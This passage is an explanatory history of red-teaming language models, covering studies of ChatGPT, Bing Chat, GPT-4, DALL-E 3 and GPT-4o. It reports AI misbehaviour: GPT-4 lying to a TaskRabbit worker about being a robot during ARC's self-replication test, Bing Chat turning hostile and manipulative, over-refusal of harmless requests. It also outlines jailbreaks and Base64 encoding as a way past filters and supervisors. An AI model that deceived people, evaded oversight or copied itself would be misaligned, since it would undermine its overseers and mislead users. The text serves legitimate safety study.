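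| Reliability | 63.2% correct on questions about common misconceptions | 24 of 100 free-form answers contained false information |
| Toxicity | 0.5% of replies toxic | 42 of 43 replies toxic when the model played a rude character |

ChatGPT matched or beat the other models on most of the benchmarks, although they were given five worked examples and it was given none. On the questions about misconceptions it scored 63.1 per cent, level with InstructGPT and far ahead of GPT-3, which scored 23.0. The robustness tests used film reviews and yes-or-no factual questions. Misspellings did not change ChatGPT's accuracy on either. The largest drop came from edits that changed the meaning of a text and so should have changed the answer. Those edits cut the accuracy of another model, GLM, by 13.9 per cent.

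Zhuo and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT might be less biased than its rivals, but on one of their measures it appeared more biased. Their bias score is zero for an unbiased model, positive when its answers follow a stereotype and negative when they go against it. On questions where the text supplied the right answer, ChatGPT scored −21.5 per cent, further from zero than InstructGPT (−16.8) or GPT-3 (−13.3), so it may have overcorrected for stereotypes.

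In the bias case study, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a program that would use a person's age, race and gender to decide whether they belonged to a given occupation, and repeated the request for 100 occupations. The programs were biased in 87 per cent of cases, but any program that did as the user asked would be biased, so this figure mostly measures how seldom ChatGPT objected. It is more worrying that 31 per cent were still biased after the user asked ChatGPT to remove the bias. In another test, ChatGPT gave a disputed island to Japan when asked in Japanese and to Russia when asked in Russian, and described the dispute only when asked in English. Its translations into English from German, French and Chinese scored between 27 and 43 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with a reference translation, while those from Akan, Samoan and Southern Sotho scored between 8 and 11.

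For the jailbreak test, two of the researchers wrote 100 requests for help with unsafe, unethical or illegal acts. ChatGPT answered two of them outright, and it answered 95 of the other 98 after the researchers disguised them. The same two people judged the replies, and they counted any answer, even one that would not have helped anyone do harm. A song about selling drugs, for example, may contain nothing a dealer could use. The toxicity result needs similar caution because the researchers chose characters known for rudeness and asked for toxic language, and an automated scorer judged the replies. Still, these attacks took little skill, and their success shows that ChatGPT had learned to recognise the usual form of a harmful request more than its purpose.

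Zhuo and colleagues concluded that the main benchmarks of the day were not enough to test ChatGPT. They also warned that it might have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would inflate its scores.

### Hostile and unfamiliar text

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, studied the narrower question of whether the model could still do routine language tasks when the text was misleading or unfamiliar. The misleading texts came from benchmarks whose makers had added typing errors, irrelevant web links and other distractions, or had written examples to fool earlier models. For these texts, Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate, which here means the share of texts the model labelled wrongly, not the share of harmful requests it fulfilled.

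| Task | ChatGPT's errors | Best other model | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 39.9% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Do these two questions mean the same? | 18.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Does one statement follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 32.2% | 44.6% | 66.7% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 34.5% | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 24.7% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
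| Harder examples of the third task | 55.3% | 57.7% | 66.7% |

ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every task, though on the hardest one it was still wrong more than half the time. Many of the other nine models did little better than chance. Some of ChatGPT's leads were tiny. On the film-review test, which had only 148 examples, it made 59 mistakes (39.9 per cent) and the next-best model made 60 (40.5 per cent). The tests were small partly because OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT, which would have let developers' software send it requests automatically.

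These results look inconsistent with the film reviews in the other study, where misspellings did not hurt ChatGPT's performance. The difference is probably due to the difficulty of the altered texts. Zhuo and colleagues made general changes, such as misspellings and extra spaces, while Wang and colleagues used benchmarks built to mislead. An average user's typing errors may have very little effect on a model even if a determined person can still confuse it.

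To test ChatGPT on unfamiliar text, Wang and colleagues used product reviews and medical dialogues from 2022, which were newer than most of its training data. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. ChatGPT scored 60.6 on the reviews, the same as a much smaller model. On the medical dialogues, which required choosing among 50 diagnoses, it came first with 20.2, against 4.0 for guessing. That score is still low for medical diagnosis, though ChatGPT usually offered suggestions and advised the patient to see a doctor instead of giving a firm answer. The researchers acknowledged that similar reviews and medical texts were common online, so the material may have been more familiar to ChatGPT than they intended. They also noted that text classification tests are a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves in conversation.

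Zhuo and colleagues tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues tested the 13 February 2023 version. OpenAI replaced both long ago, so none of these figures describes a current model.

### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on a newer OpenAI model, which Microsoft identified in March as GPT-4. Microsoft disclosed more about its preparations than OpenAI had about ChatGPT's. It said that extensive red teaming with OpenAI had begun in the late summer of 2022 and included attempts to draw out harmful answers and find ways to misuse the chatbot.

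Users soon began posting a different kind of conversation. In one that started with a question about cinema times, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and became hostile when the user corrected it. On 16 February, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had pressed it with personal questions, but he was not trying to get anything dangerous from it.

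By then, Microsoft had published its own explanation. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft's testers had looked for misuse of a search engine. Many users were treating the chatbot as company, though, and Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for social entertainment.

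Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. But testers could have found the general problem by holding longer conversations, even if nobody would have predicted the declaration of love. A year before Bing Chat's launch, DeepMind's automated attacks had shown that one offensive answer made another more likely. This happens because a chat model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies.

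On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns in a session and 50 in a day. After the fifth turn, the conversation was cleared and the user had to start again. The company said that most people found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit prevented the long conversations in which the model behaved badly, but it also hindered users with long, innocent tasks. It changed only the system around the model, so the model's underlying tendency remained. Within days, after users complained, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day.

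## Experts test GPT-4 before its release, 2022 to 2023

While the public was attacking ChatGPT, a much smaller group of outside experts was testing GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022 and began recruiting the experts that same month. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card that described what the testers had found and what the company had changed. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) quoted John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, who did not think he had seen another developer write so concretely about the harm its own system could do.

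### Who the testers were

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release. Some specialized in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, or cybersecurity. Others worked on fairness, disinformation, law, education, healthcare or economics, and a few studied AI alignment or had run trust and safety teams in industry. OpenAI chose fields in which earlier models had caused problems or users were showing more interest. The system card names 41 of the testers and states that taking part did not mean they endorsed the release.

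More than a dozen of the experts spoke to the Financial Times. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and OpenAI had paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour. If all 50 experts put in similar hours, the whole campaign took between 500 and 2,000 hours. ChatGPT's first million users would have spent more than 16,000 hours with it if each had used it for one minute. The experts had to make up for their limited time with knowledge. A chemist can tell a working answer from nonsense, but nobody had established that Anthropic's crowdworkers could.

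OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers introduced biases. Most testers had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding testers favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

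Nathan Labenz, who ran a video-editing start-up, gave a less flattering account of the project in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay he published after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. Labenz had tried GPT-4 as a customer, asked whether there was a safety review, and joined the red team. He counted about 30 participants, thought only half were engaged, and wrote that most were unskilled at prompting language models. OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. He believed that participants therefore repeatedly underestimated the model, often because their prompts stopped it from reasoning step by step. Labenz says he worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay, which would total more than 600 hours, far outside the range the newspaper reported. He left about four months before the release, so his account does not cover the later rounds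 of testing.

### The versions they tested

The system card compares two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but had added few safety measures. It trained GPT-4-launch, the version it released, to be more helpful and harmless. The experts tested GPT-4-early and several unfinished versions of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before its release.

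Much of the testing used models with few restraints. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin that she spent most of her roughly 10 hours on a "non-safety" version, which let her find out how much the model knew about specialised security topics it might otherwise have refused to discuss. Labenz described the version he used as trained to be "purely helpful". When he played an extremist who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Late in his time on the project, OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse all unsafe requests, but that version still answered a question about killing as many people as possible.

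OpenAI left the base model, which had learned only to predict text, out of the comparison. The company says the experts had trouble getting it to show the behaviour they were looking for. This is probably because a base model continues a text instead of answering it. If a chemist types a question, the model may add more questions, as though completing an exam paper. To get an answer, the chemist needs a skill other than chemistry, that of writing the opening of a document in which the answer would naturally come next.

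This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the base model already has most of the abilities of the finished one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams the company tried. Safety training changes which abilities a user can easily reach. Burden told Gaulkin that "all bets are off" if someone steals the base model and trains it for another purpose.

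### Dangerous chemistry

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He had connected the model to software that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the model also found a place to have the compound made.

OpenAI describes a similar experiment with a harmless starting point, a leukaemia drug. A tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the literature, looking up and modifying molecules, and checking what suppliers sold, and the model found alternative compounds that were on sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the package came to the tester's home anyway. OpenAI did not know whether this was a mistake or the supplier had recognised the tester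 as a university researcher.

Other experts tested whether GPT-4 would help someone who wanted to acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was that the model could gather public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert. The finding is plausible, but how much time GPT-4 saved is uncertain, because OpenAI did not report how many questions or people the comparison involved, and Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous testing of speed.

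Many of the model's answers were vague or impractical, and long sets of instructions were especially likely to contain errors. OpenAI pointed out that a weapon also requires materials and equipment that are hard to get. The testers assessed what the model could do but did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it this way. Burden doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone trying to make a weapon, though he worried about the time the model could save. The testers also failed to get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, although it readily altered known ones. This seems to conflict with the newspaper's report that White got an entirely new nerve agent from the model. His additional software may explain the difference, or "new" may mean different things in the two accounts.

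OpenAI responded by collecting more training data on refusing requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. One expert had presented such a request as an unfinished text for the model to complete. The early version supplied the procedure, but the launch version refused. The Financial Times wrote that the findings had allowed OpenAI to ensure such results would not appear in the public release. OpenAI itself said only that it had reduced the risk in many areas, and it gave no before-and-after figure for chemistry.

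The risk from connected software grew soon after the launch, when OpenAI introduced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services. The company told the newspaper that it had tested plug-ins beforehand. José Hernández-Orallo, a tester from the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, still worried about what would happen once people connected the model to the internet.

### Advice on illegal acts

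GPT-4-early gave more detailed help with crime than earlier models had. OpenAI reports that the model would direct users to sellers of illegal goods, explain how to launder money and help plan attacks. The launch version refused the same requests in nearly all of OpenAI's published examples. The company picked those examples by hand, so they do not show how often the launch version refused in general.

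Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 was poor at writing software to exploit security flaws. But they found it could write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, if the user supplied some background on the victim. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests of this kind. Kahn and other security testers told the Financial Times that the model's responses became considerably safer over the months they tested it.

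OpenAI's fixes were incomplete. Labenz wrote that the phishing instructions he had used as a tester worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023. The version OpenAI introduced that month refused them but complied when he phrased the request more subtly. In Futurism's *How About a Break?*, another tester, Aviv Ovadya, said he had recently got ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write scam emails and conspiracy propaganda on the first attempt by saying the material was for educational purposes. He did not say which model ChatGPT was using, so his result is weaker evidence about GPT-4 than Labenz's.

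OpenAI published two jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-4-launch. One asked the model to answer normally, then answer again as a character who did the opposite. The other exploited the system message, the instructions a developer writes to tell the model how to behave in a particular product. OpenAI called this second method one of the most effective ways to break the model at the time. It is difficult to block because the model has to follow developers' instructions to be useful, and a hostile developer can also write a system message.

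### Stereotypes and invented facts in other languages

Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. She told the Financial Times that it invented a higher proportion of names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. It also expressed overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in its later versions. Gollo noticed prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups, and said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me".

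OpenAI had a method for reducing false statements. For facts about the world, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong and used them to train the preference model. For tasks such as summarising an article, where everything in the answer should come from a given text, it had GPT-4 correct itself:

1. GPT-4 answers the request.
2. It reads its own answer and lists anything made up.
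3. It rewrites the answer without those parts.
4. It checks the new answer, and repeats the process up to five times if it still finds a problem.

OpenAI then added each original answer and its corrected version to the preference model's training data, as examples of a worse and a better reply. This method takes few resources, but it can only remove made-up claims that GPT-4 can detect.

These measures made GPT-4 more accurate on OpenAI's tests, but the company had designed and tested its safety work mostly in English and from a US point of view. It wrote that some evidence suggested the measures also worked in other languages, but that it had not tested this robustly. OpenAI had much stronger evidence that the model was knowledgeable in many languages. When it translated a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 did better in 24 of 26 languages than any earlier model had done in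 English.

Social biases remained in both versions. Training a model to refuse can help when a user openly asks for a slur or a stereotype, but it does little about biased answers to innocent questions. It can also introduce a new bias if the model refuses to insult one group but agrees to insult another. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity, but found that the model's portrayals of different genders still reflected social disparities. Refusals could also depend on the form of a request. OpenAI later added to the system card that GPT-4 had accepted some image requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

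### Teaching GPT-4 when to refuse

Before training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and a list of words to find and remove documents from the training text that were likely to contain inappropriate erotic material. The filter covered only erotic content, so the chemistry knowledge that worried the experts stayed in. Removing that knowledge would have made the model less useful to students and chemists.

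Most of the later training was ordinary RLHF. OpenAI told its trainers to rank refusals highly when a request broke its policies. It also had people try to get round the model's intended behaviour and rank the answers they got, as Anthropic had done with its crowdworkers.

Rankings alone were too crude, because when the instructions to trainers did not cover a case, the preference model learned whatever the trainers happened to prefer. GPT-4-early gave dangerous answers to some messages and refused harmless ones. In one example from the technical report, it refused to tell a user where to buy cheap cigarettes on the grounds that they were harmful or illegal.

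OpenAI therefore added a second judge, which it called a rule-based reward model. The judge was GPT-4 itself, working from a rubric, a written set of rules for grading an answer. During training:

1. The model answers a message.
2. The judge reads the answer, in most cases along with the message, and the rubric.
3. It puts the answer into one of the rubric's categories. A simple rubric has four: a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for example), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer.
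4. The model earns a reward if the category is the right one for that message. For a message asking for help with a crime, this is a refusal in the right style. For a harmless message, it is a safe answer.

One rubric in the system card has 18 categories. It classifies answers by whether they refuse, give reasons, and contain harmful material, and divides the harmful ones by subject.

The new reward has to be large enough to overrule the preference model when that model is wrong. In the simplest version, the total reward for an answer is

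*R* = *s* + *w*

where *s* is the preference model's score and *w* is the amount OpenAI attaches to the category the judge chose. Suppose the preference model gives a fluent but harmful answer 2 points and a short refusal 0.5. The refusal's *w* must then be more than 1.5 points higher than the harmful answer's, or training will still favour the harmful one. OpenAI calculated weights for this purpose, and also rewrote some of the preference model's training data where it conflicted with the rules.

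Rewarding refusals can make a model refuse too much, a problem Anthropic had already seen in its evasive assistant. To prevent this, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible. For example, a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house might become a question about what a locksmith does when a customer has lost a key. The judge then checked that GPT-4 answered the permitted requests.

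The Decoder's *Rule-based rewards* describes a later version of the method. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were about as safe as models trained on human feedback and wrongly refused fewer safe requests. The method is harder to apply to subjective tasks, where clear rules are hard to write. When GPT-4 judges GPT-4, the judge may also miss the same things as the model it is grading.

OpenAI took most of the messages for this training from users who had consented, but added some that the red team's experts had written. In its launch announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted, the company credited both its adversarial testing programme and ChatGPT with helping to improve the model.

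### Monitoring what users do

OpenAI expected some attacks to get past the training, so it also monitored how people used the model. Automated classifiers flagged content that might break the company's rules, and human reviewers checked whether the classifiers were right. A user who repeatedly sent forbidden requests could get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Staff also investigated unusual patterns in requests from other companies' software to find new kinds of abuse.

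OpenAI used GPT-4 to help build some of these classifiers. It gave the model a written content policy and texts to label. When the model labelled a text wrongly, staff looked for a gap or ambiguity in the policy and revised it. The model could then label large amounts of training data for a smaller classifier, with people checking the results.

Monitoring works best against people who keep trying, because someone who succeeds on the first attempt may already have what they want by the time OpenAI suspends the account. Classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI warned that its classifiers could label a text as hateful when people from another culture would not.

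### How much safer the released model was

OpenAI published several figures on the results.

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less than GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, according to policy | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic continuations of sentences from the web | 0.73%, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
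| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding additions to a given text | 29 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions | About 60%, against 30% for an earlier version |

The 82 per cent reduction is relative to GPT-3.5's rate. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9, and if GPT-3.5 had answered 10, GPT-4 would have answered about 2. OpenAI says on its product page that the figure comes from "our internal evaluations". The company wrote the policy that defined a wrong answer, chose the test messages and ran the test. It had built such tests partly for the subjects where it was trying to improve the model, so the improvement may have been smaller elsewhere.

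Most of these figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so they do not isolate the effect of the red team's work from OpenAI's other changes. Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch on the same requests would have isolated it better, but for harmful requests the system card includes only selected examples.

The figures also come from fixed sets of messages, but an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. OpenAI wrote in the card's opening summary that its measures were limited and "remain brittle in some cases", and later that the model still had a latent ability to produce harmful content. Both statements can be true even if the average rate of bad answers fell sharply.

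### Testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power and make copies of itself without human help. No language model was known to have this ability, and a program that did might be very hard to shut down.

ARC ran GPT-4 in a simple program that looped. At each step the model could reason in writing, run computer code or hand part of the task to another copy of itself. ARC tested whether this program, given a cloud server, a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC also tested the program on narrower tasks, such as phishing a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the current one.

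In the best-known example, GPT-4 contacted a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

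GPT-4 could tell a useful lie during a task, but ARC found it ineffective at the full task of replicating itself and gathering resources. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet do this.

OpenAI acknowledged that this test had limits. ARC did not have access to the final model, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and both improvements could help with replication. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), as a determined attacker with a stolen copy might. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released version, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for that work.

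ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should describe its work on GPT-4 as an audit. The work had been an informal trial under a confidentiality agreement, with no formal expectation that the results would affect the release. Disputes over the terms for outside evaluators arose in the following years.

The team published fuller experiments later in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) broadened the question from whether a model could copy itself to whether it could also adapt to new obstacles. The team reported in *ARC Evals new report* that casual users of the GPT-4 versions it had tested were highly unlikely to come close to this without fine-tuning, which supports the earlier conclusion about ordinary users. But the team also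 found that the program built around a model significantly affected what the model could do, and that further training by the developer could increase the relevant abilities even when it was for another purpose.

### Deciding to release GPT-4

OpenAI spent about six months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4, partly because it worried that the release would push competitors to hurry and neglect safety. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions, who expected that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce this pressure. OpenAI still released the model in March, and described the decision as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use.

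Labenz had supported a release because he thought the benefits would greatly outweigh the harm. But he told OpenAI that it did not have the model under control, and that a more powerful successor might be too dangerous to release without better safety methods. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and OpenAI would not tell him. By his account, he then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it, and the company removed him from the red team for talking to people outside. His view of OpenAI improved after ChatGPT appeared, because the company was trying its safety training on a weaker model first and the safeguards were much better than those he had tested.

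In the system card, OpenAI recommended that developers require assurance that a model is safe enough once it passes a "safety critical threshold". OpenAI did not say where that threshold lay or what red-team result would have stopped GPT-4's release.

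## Turning findings into repeatable tests, 2023 to 2024

The public saw most of the experts' findings about GPT-4 as selected examples, which could not show whether the next version would have the same problems. OpenAI saves many checkpoints (versions of a model at different points in its training) and cannot bring back 50 experts for each one, so it began using testers' findings to build tests that software could rerun whenever the model changed.

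OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports a small finding about GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. When testers showed it the flags of different states and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Turning this finding into a repeatable test would require many more sets of pictures, a rule for the right behaviour and a way to mark the answers automatically. The rule is easy to write here, because the order of the pictures should make no difference. For many other findings, people have to argue about the rule before anyone can write the test.

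### Planning a campaign

In a November 2024 white paper describing OpenAI's method, Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for using outside testers. Outsiders may discover risks that nobody had anticipated, they may find ways past existing safeguards, and they can assess the models independently. Some risks also need a specialist to judge them. For example, scientists helped assess how well o1, a family of OpenAI models designed for harder reasoning, could develop protocols for biological experiments.

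One campaign can't serve all these purposes equally well. Someone looking for unknown dangers needs freedom to explore and perhaps a model without safeguards, while someone testing the safeguards needs them switched on. OpenAI therefore starts with a threat model, which describes what could go wrong and who might cause it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, for each subject, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In law, the answer might be that a model invents a court case and a client loses as a result, without anyone having attacked the model.

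The company's staff usually choose the first subjects, because they have seen the early test results. The outside experts can then widen or narrow the list. The subjects also determine who should take part. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting on its own to gain power. For DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator, experience with misleading pictures and social bias mattered more.

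OpenAI then chooses which version of the model the testers will use and how they will reach it. An API lets testers send many requests. The ordinary product better shows what users will see. A special testing platform can show several answers to the same message side by side, making it easier to notice that one answer in four is bad.

Testers also need instructions, which may cover the model's known weaknesses, its existing safeguards, the subjects to focus on and the format for reporting problems. Nathan Labenz had complained that GPT-4's testers got little guidance. Ahmad and colleagues call instructions a critical part of the method, but keep them open-ended when the aim is to explore. At the end of the campaign, staff sort the reports and decide which to turn into tests.

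### What each level of access can show

The same harmful answer can mean different things depending on which version of the model produced it. From a model with no safeguards, it shows what the model is able to do. From the finished product, it shows that the safeguards have failed. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| What testers get | What they can learn | What they can miss |
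|---|---|---|
| A version from before release with no safeguards | Which new abilities are emerging, early enough to guide later training | The model's full abilities, and how safe the product will be |
| A version from before release with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses as intended, and what later training has enabled it to do | How safe the product will be |
| A version from before release with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether filters and other parts of the system work too | The effect of monitoring and account bans, which may not yet be in place |
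| The released product | How well all the safeguards work together | Problems that reach users before the testers find them |

The least restricted version of a model can reveal less than a more restricted one. GPT-4's testers found that a model trained only to predict text is hard to use, so testers may conclude that it lacks an ability when they have failed to bring it out. OpenAI may also have to build an unguarded version specially, which takes engineers' time.

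Early findings can also go out of date before anyone acts on them. A tester might report a dangerous answer that the developer's next round of training would have removed anyway. If testers wait for the final version, their findings will describe the real product, but the developer will have less time to change it. OpenAI often deals with this by giving testers several versions during a campaign.

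### Deciding what counts as a failure

Staff first check whether an existing company policy covers a tester's finding and, if so, whether the model's answer violated it. OpenAI draws on its usage policies, which set out what customers may do, the categories in its automated content filter, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Some violations, such as a user's repeated attempts at fraud, are not visible in any single answer, so the company has to detect them by monitoring accounts.

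If no policy covers the finding, staff can write a new one or change their description of how the model should behave. Early testing of GPT-4o, the 2024 model that can listen and speak, led OpenAI to set two rules for what the model should say about a person based on their voice alone. The model should refuse to guess things a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence or religion. If asked about an accent, it may answer, but should make clear that it is going by the sound. Staff could then mark the model's answers against these rules.

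A policy can also be too strict. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, tested GPT-4V in 2023 with a group that grew from nearly 200 users to 16,000. Many of them wanted descriptions of faces, including those of relatives who had died. OpenAI had made the model refuse many questions about people in photographs because of privacy and bias risks. After hearing from these users, OpenAI began designing an exception to let the Be My Eyes product describe faces without naming anyone. A test that counted every refusal as correct would have marked such a description as a failure.

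Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and OpenAI may disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI makes the final decision, which limits how independent the exercise can be. If an outside expert reports a serious problem but the company decides to permit the behaviour, no later test will count it as a failure.

### From testers' prompts to an automated check for DALL-E 3

In ChatGPT, a request for a DALL-E 3 picture went first to GPT-4, which wrote a more detailed prompt for the image generator. GPT-4 could therefore refuse the request or take out the part that broke the rules. For example, it could replace a politician's name with "a political leader". Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI built a test of this step:

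1. Testers explored the system freely. They found gaps in its defences against misleading images, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm.
2. OpenAI chose some of these problems and used the testers' prompts as seeds, or starting examples.
3. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts based on the seeds.
4. The language model in front of DALL-E 3 responded to the prompts.
5. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked each response. The system passed if the language model had refused the request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy.

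Once the set of prompts exists, software can repeat the last two steps on each new version. The test also takes little compute, because it can catch a failure before DALL-E 3 generates an image. But it checks only text, and testers had found that innocent words could produce forbidden images. Such a prompt might pass the test, so OpenAI also needed classifiers that examined the finished image.

OpenAI's earlier *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives a slightly different account. It names requests from early users and examples written by GPT-4 as the main sources of test prompts, and does not list the red team's prompts among them. The two accounts are compatible if GPT-4 based its examples on the testers' prompts, but OpenAI made that connection only in the white paper, 13 months later.

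The card does show how such tests can compare two versions of a system. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for pictures of public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5 per cent of the images from an early version of DALL-E 3 and in none from the launch version. The company then ran the launch version on 500 requests from early users that it already knew were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7 per cent did. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent of the requests, the image system blocked another 29.0 per cent, and about 36.5 per cent produced pictures without a public figure. The launch version did worse on the real requests even though they asked for public figures less openly.

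OpenAI saw a much larger gap of this kind when it tested its classifier for sexual images. It scored the classifier on a scale where 100 means it ranks every sexual image above every harmless one, and 50 is no better than guessing. The first version scored 98.4 on a set of images labelled as red-team data, which alone would have suggested there was almost nothing to fix, but only 63.7 on images from early users. After engineers corrected mislabelled training images and added pictures in which only a small area was offensive, the scores rose to 98.8 and 85.1.

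### Testing whether GPT-4 could write in code

GPT-4's testers also found that it could read and write text in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Computers can easily decode Base64, but most people cannot read it. A filter that looks for dangerous words may miss them in this form, and two models could use it to exchange messages that a human supervisor would not understand at a glance.

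OpenAI responded with tests that went beyond Base64. One model had to encrypt or compress text, and another had to recover it. Software can score these tests by comparing the recovered text with the original, so nobody needs to decide whether an answer is offensive or dangerous. The tests measure an ability, though, so a high score is not in itself a failure. OpenAI would still need a separate test of whether encoding a forbidden request gets it past the safeguards.

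### Four rounds of testing for GPT-4o

GPT-4o could take in text, sound, images and video, and it could respond to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as quickly as a person in conversation. Earlier voice assistants often turned speech into text, had a language model answer the text, and then read the answer aloud. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network that handled sound directly, so its speech could go wrong in ways that a transcript would not show.

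OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The group was much broader than GPT-4's mostly Western testers. Testing ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What went in and came out | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Sound and text in, sound and text out | One message and one reply |
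| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Images also went in | Single replies and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and candidates for release, with better safeguards | Images also came out | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Sound and video in, sound out | Longer conversations in real time |

The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part in more than one. The model was easiest to change during the first phase, but it is unclear how many languages that phase's ten testers could cover, because OpenAI gave the number of languages only for the whole campaign.

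Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and ChatGPT's iPhone app for the last. This order follows the white paper's levels of access quite closely. The first group could see how the model behaved before its safeguards were ready, and the last could try something close to the real product, in which a person can interrupt the model while it is talking. Single exchanges would not have shown how the model behaved in a long conversation, where Bing Chat had gone wrong a year earlier.

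### When the model copied its user's voice

On rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o answered in a voice like that of the person talking to it. OpenAI published a recording in which the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then, without being asked to do an impression, continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. This probably happened because the model had learned to continue audio the way other chat models continue text, and a recording of one person speaking often continues with the same person.

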